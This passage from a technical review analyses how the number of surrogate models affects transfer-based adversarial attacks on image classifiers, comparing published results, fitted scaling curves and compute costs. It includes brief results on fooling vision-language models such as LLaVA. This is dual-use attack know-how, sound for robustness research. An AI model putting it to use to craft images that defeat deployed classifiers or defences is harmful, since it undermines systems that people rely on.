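| Inception v3 | 37.4% | a surrogate itself |
| ViT | 14.5% | 32.2% |
| PiT | 22.5% | 52.6% |
| Visformer | 26.2% | 67.5% |
| Swin | 28.1% | 65.3% |
| Adversarially trained model | 40.6% | 43.4% |
| Model behind a denoiser | 17.9% | 63.0% |

With one convolutional surrogate, attacks fooled other convolutional networks clearly more easily than the four transformers. Adding three more convolutional surrogates raised average success on the transformers from 22.8% to 54.4%, which again contradicts the idea that convolutional surrogates don't help against transformers. Success against the adversarially trained model hardly changed.

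The benchmark can't measure how much a larger ensemble helps against ordinary convolutional targets, because all four of those targets are also used as surrogates. The attack succeeds against them 99.4% to 100% of the time, but these are white-box results. The published averages of 38.3% for one surrogate and 66.8% for four include white-box results, so they don't measure transfer alone.

Better algorithms made more difference than the three extra surrogates. Using only ResNet-50 as the surrogate, an attack called OPS, which applies randomly perturbed transformations as it computes gradients, fooled ViT 90.6% of the time and Swin 96.3%. Wang and colleagues warn that comparing different categories of attack directly may mislead, because effectiveness varies widely between categories and an attacker can combine them. They also note that many recent attacks compute gradients on many altered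 copies of the image, which requires more computation. Even so, the result shows that a single model can provide much of the variety that an ensemble does.

The contrast is even greater for targeted attacks, where the plain four-surrogate ensemble failed almost completely on all four transformers, not only on Swin. It succeeded only 40.4% of the time on VGG-16, which was one of its surrogates. L2T, an attack that learns which image transformations to combine, used ResNet-50 alone and succeeded 41.5% to 93.6% of the time on the four transformers. Ensembles made targeted transfer possible in 2016, but in these results it could fail with four surrogates and succeed with one.

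The benchmark results also support the earlier evidence on mixing surrogates. With four ordinary surrogates, CWA fooled ViT 23.9% of the time, less often than plain averaging. Chen and colleagues also found CWA weaker with their four ResNets, where it fooled ViT-B/16 46.6% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the momentum attack. CWA had a large advantage only when the ensemble included adversarially trained models.

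### Separating the number from the models

Going from two surrogates to four makes the ensemble larger, but it also adds two particular models. A rise in success could come from better averaging, as the theory in the previous section describes, or from one added model that happens to resemble the target. Testing the attack on more images doesn't separate these explanations, because it only reduces the sampling error. With 1,000 images, the standard error is already at most about 1.6 percentage points, far less than the differences between ensembles of the same size.

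Those differences are large. In the AdaEA table, plain averaging over three surrogates fooled transformers between 10.8% and 69.8% of the time. The average was 30.8% for the four ensembles of three and 33.8% for the three ensembles of four. With a 59-point spread among ensembles of three, a three-point effect from the number of surrogates would be undetectable.

Changing the surrogates while keeping N at four can affect success as much as adding more. Chen and colleagues also tested their attacks with their four ResNet surrogates replaced by the four ordinary networks that Dong and colleagues had used. Under the momentum attack, success rose from 81.6% to 92.3% on Inception v3 but fell from 96.1% to 80.3% on ResNet-152.

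To isolate the effect of N, a researcher would have to draw many ensembles of each size at random from one pool, test them all on the same held-out targets and average the results. The small studies fall far short of this. The six surrogates in the AdaEA table can form 15 pairs, 20 triples and 15 sets of four. Chen and colleagues tested only one pair, four triples and three sets of four, which they chose to vary the balance of convolutional networks and transformers.

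Even exact average success rates at two or three ensemble sizes would not reveal the shape of the curve. In the AdaEA paper, plain averaging achieves 9.5% on convolutional targets at N = 2 and 31.6% at N = 4. A log-linear curve through both points gains 22 points per doubling and predicts 98% at N = 32. A curve whose gap below a ceiling shrinks in proportion to 1/N also fits both points exactly, but it predicts 51% at N = 32 and never exceeds 54%. Measuring N = 3 as well would hardly help, because the two curves predict 22% and 24% there, while the four three-model ensembles tested in the paper ranged from 15% to 51%.

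## The log-linear fit over 64 public classifiers

The small studies tested too few ensembles to reveal the shape of the curve. Liu and colleagues posted a much larger experiment in November 2024 and revised the paper in May and June 2025. They drew ensembles at random from one pool of 64 public classifiers, doubled the number of surrogates (N) repeatedly from 1 to 64, and tested the attacks on seven targets chosen to differ from the surrogates. This design comes close to separating the effect of the number of surrogates from the effect of which ones are used. They concluded that the relationship is log-linear, with success rising by the same number of percentage points each time N doubles.

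### The set-up

The targets include Swin transformers; ConvNeXts, which are convolutional networks that borrow features from transformers; and ResNeXts, which are relatives of ResNet. The 100 photographs came from the NIPS 2017 contest set. Each attack was targeted at one of five labels (cat, car, ship, deer or bird), with ε = 8/255. Classifiers rarely give the chosen label to an unaltered photograph of something else, so mistakes that the target would have made anyway don't inflate these curves.

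The attack combines CWA, which searches for an image in a flat, low region of every surrogate's loss, with the spectrum simulation attack (SSA). SSA randomly changes the strength of the image's spatial frequencies before computing each gradient, so the surrogates receive a slightly different image each time. Liu and colleagues chose SSA after comparing CWA plus SSA with CWA plus momentum.

| Target | Car, momentum | Car, SSA | Ship, momentum | Ship, SSA |
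|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin v2 | 44% | 65% | 36% | 62% |
| ConvNeXt | 52% | 58% | 53% | 62% |
| ResNet-50 | 69% | 79% | 66% | 77% |

The switch to SSA added between 6 and 26 points without adding a single model. (ResNet-50 also appears in the list of surrogates, so its figures may not measure transfer.)

Drawing surrogates at random has a large advantage over the hand-picked ensembles of the earlier studies, because the expected mix of models is the same at every N, with 54 convolutional networks to every 10 transformers or hybrids. In the AdaEA experiments, going from two surrogates to four also changed the balance between convolutional networks and transformers.

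The chance of having at least one useful surrogate still grows with N. A single random surrogate has an 84% chance of being a convolutional network. About half of all possible ensembles of four contain no transformer, compared with about 4% of ensembles of sixteen. Since attacks transfer better within a family, some of the gain against Swin probably comes from the rising chance that the ensemble includes a transformer rather than from better averaging. An attacker who picks a transformer at the start gets this benefit without adding more models.

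Larger draws are also less independent because they share more models. On average, two random ensembles of 8 have 1 model in common, while two of 32 have 16. Results at large N would therefore vary little from draw to draw, even if a different pool of 64 classifiers gave quite different results.

### The formula and its two constants

Liu and colleagues summarise their results as

success = α log N + C,

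where success is a fraction between 0 and 1. Since log 1 is zero, C is the fitted success rate with one surrogate. The slope α sets the return on further surrogates. With natural logarithms, each doubling adds 0.69α, so an α of 0.10 means about seven percentage points per doubling. Going from 32 surrogates to 64 then adds as much as going from one to two, although it takes 32 times as many new models. The number of gradients needed for one photograph, over the 40 iterations of the attack, rises from at least 40 with one surrogate to at least 2,560 with 64.

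According to the paper, C varies with the attack's settings, the models' architecture and the target label. The paper claims that, for a given target label, the slope α depends only on architecture, so two target models with the same architecture have the same slope even if their settings differ. If this were true, an attacker could measure the slope on a public Swin model and predict how quickly success on a private one would rise with more surrogates.

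The evidence for a shared slope is weak. The seven targets come from at least three families, which leaves only two or three models per family on average. The slopes are also imprecise, because each curve has only seven data points and these typically miss the line by about six percentage points. If those errors are independent, the standard error of a slope is about 1.1 percentage points per doubling. Two slopes would then have to differ by roughly three percentage points per doubling to be reliably distinguished, so a slope of eight could easily be mistaken for a slope of ten.

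α also can't depend on architecture alone once the attack changes, because the same paper reports that the relationship can stop being log-linear with a different optimiser. A larger perturbation budget can't raise C without also changing the slope, since an attack that starts at 90% success can gain at most ten percentage points. The claim about α is best read as applying to one attack, one pool and one budget, at success rates that are neither very low nor very high.

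### Gradient conflict

Nobody had reported such a line before, partly because most researchers used small ensembles. Liu and colleagues also blame the optimiser. They argue that the gradients of ordinary classifiers have little visible meaning and point in more or less random directions, so they conflict more and increasingly cancel out as the ensemble grows.

To test this, the team ran the plain momentum attack and CWA with ensembles of 1 to 30 models and measured the size of the gradient after ten iterations. As N increased, the gradient shrank towards zero under the momentum attack but grew under CWA. They infer that the plain attack eventually stops making progress, whereas CWA moves the image to places where the surrogates' gradients agree.

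Some shrinkage is unavoidable. If N gradients have length 1 and the cosine similarity between any two is c, the length of their average is

√[(1 + (N−1)c) / N].

If the gradients are at right angles to each other (c = 0), the average of 30 has a length of 0.18. If their similarity is 0.02, the rough figure from the earlier test with six surrogates, the length is 0.23, and it never falls below 0.14 however large the ensemble. The lost length comes from the parts of the gradients on which the surrogates disagree, which averaging is meant to remove.

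A short average gradient doesn't stop the momentum attack from moving the image either, because each step uses only the gradient's sign at each colour value. The attack can still waste steps, for instance by raising a colour value in one iteration and lowering it in the next. Averaging over more surrogates should make this happen less, because it makes the signs more reliable at any given image.

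The measurement is also ambiguous, because a small gradient after ten iterations could mean either that the surrogates' gradients cancel out or that the attack has already fooled most of the surrogates. With the cross-entropy loss, a surrogate's gradient shrinks as the surrogate becomes confident in the attacker's target label. A better test would divide the length of the average gradient by the average length of the individual gradients. That ratio falls when gradients cancel out, but not when they all shrink together.

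Part of CWA's advantage may come from rescaling the surrogates' gradients to the same length. Suppose four of 64 surrogates have gradients ten times as large as the others. If each model's noise is independent and proportional to its gradient's size, a plain average over all 64 reduces noise only as much as an average over about 22 equally weighted models would.

The paper's comparison of algorithms is stronger evidence that the optimiser matters. The paper compares the momentum attack with CWA and with SVRE, the stochastic variance reduced ensemble attack, using results for the label "cat" averaged over all the targets. SVRE computes the average gradient of the whole ensemble, then takes a series of small trial steps using one surrogate at a time. At each step, it measures how much that surrogate's gradient has changed since the start and adds the change to the ensemble's average. This keeps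 the estimate of the average up to date with little computation and prevents any one model's peculiarities from dominating it.

SVRE and CWA both produced the straight line, and the momentum attack did worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that the scaling law occurs only with algorithms that reduce gradient conflict. Yet the momentum attack's success rate also rose with N, so gradient conflict did not stop additional surrogates from helping. The algorithm affected how much they helped, so two studies with similar pools could disagree about saturation simply because one used the momentum attack.

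### Untargeted attacks and vision-language models

The team also found a straight line for untargeted attacks on three of the targets, but only after cutting ε from 8/255 to 2/255 to keep success below 100%. This was a sensible way to keep the effect of N visible, but it means the team chose conditions in which a line could appear. The result doesn't show that an untargeted attacker with an ordinary perturbation budget gains much from 64 surrogates, since a handful might already be enough to succeed almost every time.

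Vision-language models are a harder test of the formula because they usually rely on image encoders trained on captions, whereas the surrogates were trained to sort photographs into a fixed list of classes. Liu and colleagues tested the images they had made on classifiers against three open vision-language models, LLaVA-v1.5-7b, DeepSeek-VL-7b and Phi-3-vision. Under the stricter measure, which excludes descriptions that mention noise or poor quality, success again rose with the number of classifiers. The shared features that let these attacks transfer are therefore not limited to one training task.

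(The paper's attacks on commercial systems are a separate experiment, with up to twelve CLIP encoders as surrogates.)

### Defended targets

The paper's account of targets with defences against adversarial examples changed between versions. An earlier version tested nine adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened classifiers. They included convolutional networks and transformers, built with a range of additional techniques. Any change of label counted as a success, and the success rate stayed about the same at every N.

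In that version, Liu and colleagues explained the failure by comparing maps of the image regions to which each model's loss was most sensitive. These regions were quite different for the adversarially trained models and the ordinary classifiers. The team concluded that extra surrogates help only if the surrogates and the target come from the same population of models, as their theorem assumes. They also noted that many of the adversarially trained models classify poorly, so much of the constant "success" was probably ordinary mistakes.

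The flat result is a little surprising, because the pool contains two adversarially trained classifiers, both related to Inception. Chen and colleagues found that adding two adversarially trained surrogates to four ordinary ones more than doubled CWA's success against hardened targets. A random ensemble of eight has a 24% chance of including at least one of the pool's two, and an ensemble of 32 has a 75% chance. But two such models have much less influence among 64 than among six, which may be why they made no visible difference here.

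The abstract of the June 2025 version nevertheless includes "diverse defended models" among the cases that confirm the claims of Liu and colleagues, without naming the defences. The two accounts would be compatible if the later gains came from other kinds of defence, such as a denoiser, which cleans the image before an ordinary classifier processes it. In the 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues, three extra surrogates helped far more against a model behind a denoiser than against an adversarially trained one. A perturbation that gets past the denoiser reaches a classifier that still relies on the features ordinary surrogates share, whereas an adversarially trained model has learned to ignore many of those features.

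The paper's pictures of the perturbations suggest another reason why a large ensemble might help against a denoiser. The perturbations look more like the intended object as N grows. With all 64 classifiers and a budget of 64/255, which is far too large to go unnoticed, they showed recognisable cat fur, tyres, cargo, antlers and feathers. A denoiser probably removes fine, random-looking patterns more easily than shapes that resemble real objects, so perturbations made on large ensembles might survive better. This explanation is tentative because the pictures are only examples and the paper doesn't measure how recognisable the perturbations are.

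The vision-language results are evidence against the claim that surrogates and target must come from the same population. Adding more ImageNet classifiers as surrogates improved attacks on models trained on captions, which belong to a different population. Extra surrogates seem to help whenever the target uses some of the features that the surrogates share, and the size of the gain depends on how many of those features it uses.

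### A loss that falls with log N is not falling exponentially

The paper also plots the loss on the target models, which falls as success rises. The two curves look like mirror images, so if success is linear in log N, the loss must be roughly linear in log N too. But Liu and colleagues say the loss decreases exponentially with the number of surrogates.

An exponential decline in the loss would be much faster than a decline linear in log N, where N is the number of surrogates. Suppose the loss is 8 with one surrogate and 7 with two. If the loss is linear in log N, each doubling removes one unit, so the loss is 5 with eight surrogates and 2 with 64. If it falls exponentially, each added surrogate removes an eighth of the remaining loss, so the loss is about 3.1 with eight surrogates and 0.002 with 64. In the linear case, the attacker has to double the number of surrogates for each equal reduction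 in loss, so the number needed grows exponentially.

The distinction matters for predicting how much more surrogates would help. An exponential decline would mean that adding to the 64 classifiers would barely lower the cross-entropy, whereas a decline linear in log N would mean that another 64 would lower it as much as the last 32 did. The log-linear decline can't continue forever, because cross-entropy can't fall below zero, which it would reach at N = 256 in this example.

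The paper adds that the measured decline is much tighter than the theoretical bounds of Huang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues. Those bounds are worst-case limits, so one would expect the measured loss to be much lower, whatever the shape of its curve.

### How well the line fits

For each target label, Liu and colleagues give the mean squared error of the fitted curves, averaged over the target models. The square root of this error is the typical distance between a measured point and the line.

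| Label | Squared error, success | Typical miss, success | Squared error, loss | Typical miss, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.0040 | 6.3 points | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Car | 0.0040 | 6.3 points | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Ship | 0.0038 | 6.2 points | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Deer | 0.0025 | 5.0 points | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Bird | 0.0023 | 4.8 points | 0.27 | 0.52 |

Misses of five or six percentage points are moderate. With 100 photographs, the standard error from sampling can be as high as five points, so noise alone could in principle explain why the deer and bird results fall off the line.

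This comparison somewhat overstates how well the line fits, though. If the same 100 photographs are used at every N, a set that happens to be hard to attack lowers the whole curve, and the fitted value of C absorbs the difference. The noise around the line should then be smaller than five points, so more of the misses would have to come from the random choice of surrogates or from a real bend in the curve. Fitting two constants to seven points also makes the scatter look smaller than it is, and the usual correction raises a typical miss from 6.3 points to about 7.5.

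A mean squared error of this size doesn't rule out saturation. The hypothetical attack from the discussion of theory starts at 20% success and has a ceiling of 60%, with the gap to the ceiling shrinking in proportion to 1/N. It reaches 57.5% with sixteen surrogates and gains less than two points from another 48. Yet a straight line fitted to its seven points rises by 5.8 points per doubling and has a mean squared error of 0.0040, the same as the published figures for cat and car.

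The real curves are probably straighter than the hypothetical one, because sampling noise would have pushed the error of such a bent curve above 0.0040. The direction of the misses would be better evidence of curvature than their average size. For the hypothetical attack, the line is eleven points too high at N = 1, up to seven points too low in the middle, and seven points too high at N = 64. Random noise would not produce such a regular pattern across 35 combinations of target and label.

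A straight line could arise simply because photographs differ in difficulty. Suppose the attack needs some minimum number of surrogates to work on each photograph. If equal numbers of photographs need one to two surrogates, two to four, four to eight and so on, success rises by the same amount with each doubling. The slope would then depend on the collection of photographs as much as on the models. If some photographs cannot be altered enough within the budget for the target to classify them as "cat", the line has to bend before it reaches 100%. This would be consistent with both the plateau that theory predicts and a long straight stretch below it.

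The log-linear fit cannot hold beyond 100% success, and Liu and colleagues accept that it becomes less useful as success approaches that limit. The number of surrogates needed to reach it depends on the slope. An attack that starts at 20% and gains ten points per doubling would reach 100% with 256 surrogates. At five points per doubling, it would need 65,536, and the attacker would run out of models and computing power long before then.

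The term "scaling law" comes from research on language models, where smooth trends have held as model size, data and computing power grew by many orders of magnitude. Here N doubles only six times, less than two orders of magnitude, and other curves look almost straight over such a short range. For example, suppose each doubling adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, rather than to the success rate, with success rising from 20% at N = 1 to 80% at N = 64. The best-fitting straight line is within about one percentage point of all seven points, a difference far too small to detect with 100 photographs. At N = 256, the line predicts an impossible 102%, while the log-odds curve predicts 91%.

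## Curves that flatten between 20 and 40 models

A curve that is straight in percentage points and one that is straight in log-odds diverge only near 100% success, so an experiment with very high success rates should show which fits better. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment, although the paper's main aim was to reduce the computation that large ensembles need. Success rose and then levelled off as N increased from 1 to 20. In another experiment, which used up to 40 models, the gains slowed after 20. These curves are the main evidence against the log-linear fit.

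### Twenty convolutional surrogates

The 20 surrogates are all convolutional networks: four ResNets, four VGGs, four DenseNets, three dual-path networks (a cross between ResNet and DenseNet), four other relatives of ResNet, and one NASNet. The eight targets are more varied, with two convolutional networks, two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-B) and four models with defences. Two of the defended models had adversarial training, one uses a denoiser called HGD, and one uses randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the most common answer.

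The attacks were untargeted, with ε = 16/255 and ten iterations. Every model classified all 1,000 photographs correctly before the attack, so the targets' ordinary mistakes don't raise the curves. Yang and colleagues also repeated a small version of the experiment ten times. The standard deviation for any one target was at most about one point, so the flattening is not noise.

An untargeted attack with twice the budget is much easier than the attack behind the log-linear fit. Liu and colleagues (2024) cut ε to an eighth of that doubled budget to keep untargeted success below 100%, so they would have expected Yang and colleagues' curves to flatten.

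### How much of the bend is the 100% limit

The momentum attack fooled the eight targets 72.6% of the time on average with four surrogates and 93.2% of the time with 20. That is a gain of 20.6 points over 2.32 doublings, or 8.9 points per doubling. At that rate, the attack would reach 100% with about 34 surrogates. The success rate can't go any higher, so the curve has to flatten by then, however good the surrogates are.

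On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1−p)), the same two results are 0.97 and 2.62, a rise of 0.71 per doubling. One more doubling, to N = 40, gives 3.33, or a success rate of 96.5%. The odds of success roughly double each time N doubles, from 2.6 to 1 with four surrogates to 13.7 to 1 with 20 and 28 to 1 with 40. In percentage points, this steady improvement looks like saturation, because success rises by 11.7 points between 4 and 8 surrogates, 7.3 between 8 and 16, and 4.1 between 16 and 32.

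Yang and colleagues ran the comparison with eight attacks, which allows a better check on whether the curves flatten because success rates can't exceed 100%. If that is the cause, attacks that start with higher success rates should gain fewer percentage points but remove a similar share of their failures.

| Attack | What it does | N = 4 | N = 20 | Gain in points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
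| MI | keeps a running total of gradients (momentum) | 72.6% | 93.2% | 20.6 | 75% |
| NI | looks ahead along the running total | 74.9% | 92.8% | 17.9 | 71% |
| SI | uses rescaled copies of the image | 74.9% | 92.7% | 17.8 | 71% |
| TI | allows for small shifts of the image | 79.0% | 94.5% | 15.5 | 74% |
| VT | corrects each gradient using nearby points | 85.9% | 96.4% | 10.5 | 74% |
| DI | randomly resizes and pads the image | 86.5% | 96.8% | 10.3 | 76% |
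| SSA | randomly changes spatial frequencies | 92.6% | 97.7% | 5.1 | 69% |
| PGN | seeks regions where the loss is flat | 92.9% | 97.6% | 4.7 | 66% |

The extra 16 surrogates raised the momentum attack's success rate by more than four times as many percentage points as PGN's, but they removed a similar share of each attack's failures, between 66% and 76%. The stronger attacks gained less mainly because they had fewer failures left. PGN also gained slightly less on the log-odds scale, 1.13 against 1.64 for momentum. It computes gradients at 20 points around the image in each iteration, which may already provide some of the averaging that extra models would.

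These results don't prove that the log-odds line is the right curve, because the 1/N curve that theory predicts also fits the momentum results, with a ceiling of 98.4%. At N = 40 it predicts 95.8% success, only 0.7 points below the log-odds forecast, so results this close to 100% are poor evidence for choosing between the two curves. The 1/N curve can't hold for the smallest ensembles, though, because it gives a negative success rate at N = 1.

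### The targets with room left

Averaging also hides large differences between targets. The table gives the momentum attack's results for each target, and the success rate it would have at N = 40 if log-odds kept rising at the same rate.

| Target | N = 4 | N = 20 | Forecast for N = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 89.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 91.2% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| HGD denoiser | 86.4% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
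| Adversarially trained Inception v3 | 78.3% | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 | 69.1% | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Swin-B | 52.0% | 87.4% | 93.9% |
| ViT-B | 54.7% | 85.5% | 92.1% |
| Randomised smoothing | 59.6% | 82.9% | 89.0% |

With 20 surrogates, the last three targets account for about four fifths of the remaining failures. Even perfect success on the other five would raise the overall average by only 1.3 points. On the last three, another doubling is still forecast to add six or seven points, so an attacker who cares about those targets may have good reason to keep adding models after the average flattens.

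The 100% limit explains only part of the flattening. Between N = 4 and N = 20, log-odds rose by 2.2 to 2.8 on the five easier targets but by only 1.2 to 1.9 on the three harder ones. If the limit were the only cause, I would expect these gains to be about equal. Adding convolutional surrogates probably helps less against transformers and smoothed models, which differ more from them.

A smaller perturbation budget would separate the two explanations. In Chen and colleagues' tests with six surrogates, cutting ε from 16/255 to 4/255 lowered the momentum attack's success from 59.2% to 20.5% on ViT-B/16 and from 66.0% to 26.8% on Swin-S. If Yang and colleagues' curves still flattened at 20 surrogates with ε at 4/255, the cause would have to be real saturation.

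Targeted attacks would be another good test, but Yang and colleagues report them only for a pool of four surrogates. Adding the fourth surrogate raised average targeted success on four adversarially trained models from 22.1% to 33.1%. On the two models also used in their untargeted tests, targeted success rose by 17 and 15 points, while the untargeted momentum attack gained about four points on each. The comparison is loose, because the targeted attack ran for 100 iterations and used stronger techniques, but it suggests that targeted attacks benefit more from each extra surrogate. This may be one reason why Liu and colleagues saw no plateau.

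Both teams attacked the HGD denoiser, and their results show how much the conditions matter. A later version of Liu and colleagues' paper reports that adding surrogates raised targeted success against it by more than 70 points. In Yang and colleagues' tests, only about one point remained to be gained against the same defence at N = 20.

### A fresh few models at each step

Yang and colleagues' Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA) can use many models over a run while using only a few in each iteration. In each iteration, it picks a few models at random from the pool, averages their class scores and computes the gradient. It then adds the gradient to the momentum and updates the image. Since the momentum carries earlier gradients forward, models used in different iterations can all influence the final image, while each iteration takes no more computation than it would with a small fixed ensemble.

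The simplest test used a pool of four older networks that earlier studies had used. A fixed set of three fooled the targets 40.6% of the time. Picking three of the four afresh in each iteration raised this to 45.2%, the same as using all four every time, and picking two afresh gave 44.4%. With a pool this small, using the fourth model in only some iterations gave nearly all of its benefit.

SEA, which picks four models at random from a pool of 20, raised the momentum attack's success rate from 72.6% to 88.4%. Using all 20 models in every iteration gave 93.2%, so SEA achieved about three quarters of the gain with a fifth of the computation. Averaged over the eight attacks, the success rate was 82.4% with four fixed models, 90.9% with SEA and 95.2% with all 20.

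The gain from 4 to 20 models may be slightly understated. Yang and colleagues say that an attacker with a fixed ensemble would try several sets of four and keep the best. If they chose their own fixed four this way, a random set would have done worse than 72.6%.

### Why the curve slows when the pool passes 20

The curve that extends to 40 models comes from SEA. It plots success against the size of the pool, with four models used at each step. Success rose quickly as the pool grew from 4 to 20 models and more slowly from 20 to 40. Yang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to saturation, but the attack doesn't use every model in the pool, and it leaves more of them unused as the pool grows.

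Their own formula shows how many. For a pool of s models with m picked per step, the chance that one step misses a given model is (s − m)/s. Over T steps, the expected number of different models used is

s · [1 − ((s − m)/s)ᵀ].

An attack that draws m = 4 models at each of T = 10 steps uses about 18 different models from a pool of 20 and about 26 from a pool of 40. Doubling the pool therefore increases the number of models used by less than half. Whatever the size of the pool, the attack can never use more than 40 different models, because it makes only 40 draws.

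The slowdown that Yang and colleagues saw between pools of 20 and 40 models is what one would expect without any saturation. SEA's log-odds of success rose by 0.49 per doubling of the number of models used, as that number grew from 4 to about 18. Growing the pool from 20 to 40 increases the number used only from about 18 to 26, or 0.55 of a doubling. At the same rate, success would rise from 88.4% to about 90.9%, a gain of 2.5 points, compared with 15.8 points as the pool grew from 4 to 20.

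Another of their experiments does point to real diminishing returns. At each step, they picked two models from the pool of 20, either drawing from the whole pool every time or avoiding repeats so that ten steps used every model once. Drawing from the whole pool uses about 13 different models in a run. Avoiding repeats raised that to 20 with the same amount of computation, but increased the success rate of the momentum attack only from 83.5% to 85.5%, and that of the attack that allows for shifts (TI) from 86.4% to 87.6%. For momentum, that is about three points per doubling of the models used, far less than the 8.9 points in the comparison of full ensembles. Much of the benefit of a full ensemble of 20 must therefore come from averaging more gradients in each step, which SEA deliberately avoids.

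(The team also tried learning which models to pick. This gave 83.0% for momentum, no better than chance.)

### What the extra computation buys

Wang and colleagues urge researchers to report how much computation their attacks require, and Yang and colleagues did. Crafting the 1,000 images took 5.4 minutes with momentum and four fixed surrogates, and 5.9 minutes with SEA. Using all 20 surrogates in every iteration takes about five times as long as using four, or roughly 27 minutes.

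PGN with four surrogates succeeded 92.9% of the time, almost as often as the momentum attack with 20 surrogates (93.2%). The better algorithm made up for having 16 fewer surrogates, but it took 194 minutes, about seven times as long as the momentum attack. Not every algorithm adds so much time. With four surrogates, random resizing (DI) took 5.5 minutes, hardly longer than momentum, and succeeded 86.5% of the time.

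A better attack method can also compensate for using fewer surrogates when the target is a vision-language model. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports a 60.0% success rate for a newer attack with one surrogate, compared with 46.2% for an older attack with three.

SEA requires an attacker to keep all the models in memory or load them repeatedly, so it isn't quite free, despite the paper's title. The weights of the 20 models fill about a fifth of the memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, while loading four new models for each step would add about 2.2 minutes to the run. Even with loading time included, picking two models per step from the pool of 20 took about as long as using four fixed models, or less, and was more successful for seven of the eight attacks. For the eighth, random resizing, its success rate was 0.6 points lower.

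### Whether similar models cause the flattening

Besides the 100% limit, an obvious possible cause of the flattening is redundancy among related models. Yang and colleagues tested this by attacking with four models from one family and then with one model from each of four families. Two of the targets, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, were also surrogates in their own families' ensembles, so the last column excludes both.

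| Four surrogates | Average, eight targets | Average without VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 65.6% | 55.2% |
| Dual-path | 73.0% | 67.4% |
| ResNet | 73.3% | 65.6% |
| DenseNet | 76.5% | 69.9% |
| One of each | 78.5% | 71.9% |

On the six remaining targets, the mixed ensemble beat the average family by 7.4 points but the DenseNets by only 2. In log-odds, mixing families helped about half as much as doubling N. This suggests that models within a family duplicate one another to some extent, but the quality of the family mattered more, since the DenseNets beat the VGGs by 14.7 points. On the same six targets, the older four networks reached only 34.1%, compared with 66.7% for the fixed four from the pool of 20 and 91.2% for all 20 together. Replacing the older four with the fixed four therefore added 32.6 points, while going from the fixed four to all 20 added 24.5.

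Redundancy matters far more when the target belongs to a family that the surrogates don't cover. Yang and colleagues also tested attacks built on three convolutional surrogates, which fooled the transformer DeiT-B 58.8% of the time. They then added a fourth model to the pool but still used three per step. Success rose to 63.7% when the fourth was another ResNet and 66.9% when it was another DenseNet, but to 84.4% when it was the transformer ViT-B and 93.8% when it was CaiT-S, another transformer. The pool of 20 contains no transformers, so even if its curve for ViT-B or Swin-B flattens, a 21st surrogate of another kind could still help.

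The team's measurements of gradient similarity are harder to reconcile with redundancy among the surrogates. The average cosine similarity between gradients was 0.0062 among three surrogates and 0.0055 among four. If the noise in the gradients were that weakly correlated, 20 surrogates would reduce it about as much as 18 independent ones, and 40 about as much as 32, so adding surrogates should still help noticeably well beyond 20.

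A small shared component could explain why attacks transfer even though the models' gradients are nearly at right angles. Suppose every gradient has length 1 and consists of a part that all the models share and a private part that is random. A cosine similarity of 0.006 then means that the shared part has a length of about 0.08, and the private part of one model's gradient is 13 times as long. Averaging over N models leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the private part in proportion to 1/√N, so the ratio falls to about 6 with four models, 3 with 20 and 2 with 40. Under these assumptions, the direction of each step keeps improving beyond 20 models, so saturation at 20 must have another cause.

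I don't put much weight on these similarities, though. Yang and colleagues measured them on three or four models, while the pool of 20 contains many close relatives and could easily have a higher average. Even a correlation of 0.1 would flatten the curve well before 20. The measure also barely responds to the changes it should explain. When the attack picked three of four models afresh instead of keeping the same three, success on the four defended targets rose from 30.8% to 35.1%, but the similarity between gradients in successive iterations fell only from 0.0023 to 0.0022.

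A gradient similarity near zero also does not show that models have different weaknesses. In 2016, Liu and colleagues found that networks with nearly orthogonal gradients shared many adversarial examples. They also mapped how the predicted label changes as one moves away from a photograph, and found at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels on any plane they examined. They regard this as part of the reason untargeted attacks transfer. Models can give the same label to a point some distance from an image even if the direction that raises the loss fastest is different for each of them.

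### A weak result for CWA

The two large studies disagree most directly about the optimiser. Liu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the scaling law appears only with algorithms such as CWA and SVRE, which reduce gradient conflict. Yang and colleagues tested CWA and SVRE with four fixed surrogates, along with AdaEA and SMER, which uses the surrogates in small random batches and reweights them.

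| Method | Average success | Minutes for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 72.6% | 5.4 |
| CWA | 73.2% | 9.1 |
| AdaEA | 73.8% | 88.7 |
| SVRE | 79.8% | 36.8 |
| SMER | 80.4% | 92.9 |
| SEA, pool of 20 | 88.4% | 5.9 |

CWA was barely better than a plain average. Combined with the attack that allows for shifts, it was much worse, at 65.1% against 79.0%. The plain average, supposedly the method most at risk from gradient conflict, gained 20.6 points between 4 and 20 surrogates. An untargeted attacker with a large budget therefore doesn't need a special optimiser to benefit from 20 models.

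This doesn't refute Liu and colleagues. Yang and colleagues didn't run CWA with all 20 surrogates, so they can't tell whether it would have scaled better than the plain average. Gradient conflict may also be more serious in targeted attacks, where all the surrogates must output the same label. In an untargeted attack, even gradients that point toward different wrong labels all point away from the right one.

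The type of target partly explains CWA's poor results. In Yang and colleagues' test, it beat the plain average on both convolutional targets, by about five and four points, but trailed it by four points on Swin-B, a transformer. Chen and colleagues' results with four ordinary ResNets as surrogates show the same pattern. CWA raised the momentum attack's success rate on ConvNeXt-T from 77.6% to 87.9%, but lowered it on MaxViT-T, which is partly a transformer, from 61.6% to 54.5%. When all the surrogates are convolutional, CWA seems to find weaknesses that convolutional networks share and transformers often lack.

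Liu and colleagues combined CWA with SSA, but CWA can still lower the success rate in that combination. With the same four ResNets, SSA alone fooled ViT-B/16 81.4% of the time, while SSA with CWA fooled it 71.7% of the time. The few transformers in Liu and colleagues' pool of 64 may have prevented this drop, but an untargeted attack on a transformer using a similar pool might work better without CWA.

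## Choosing and weighting surrogates from a large pool

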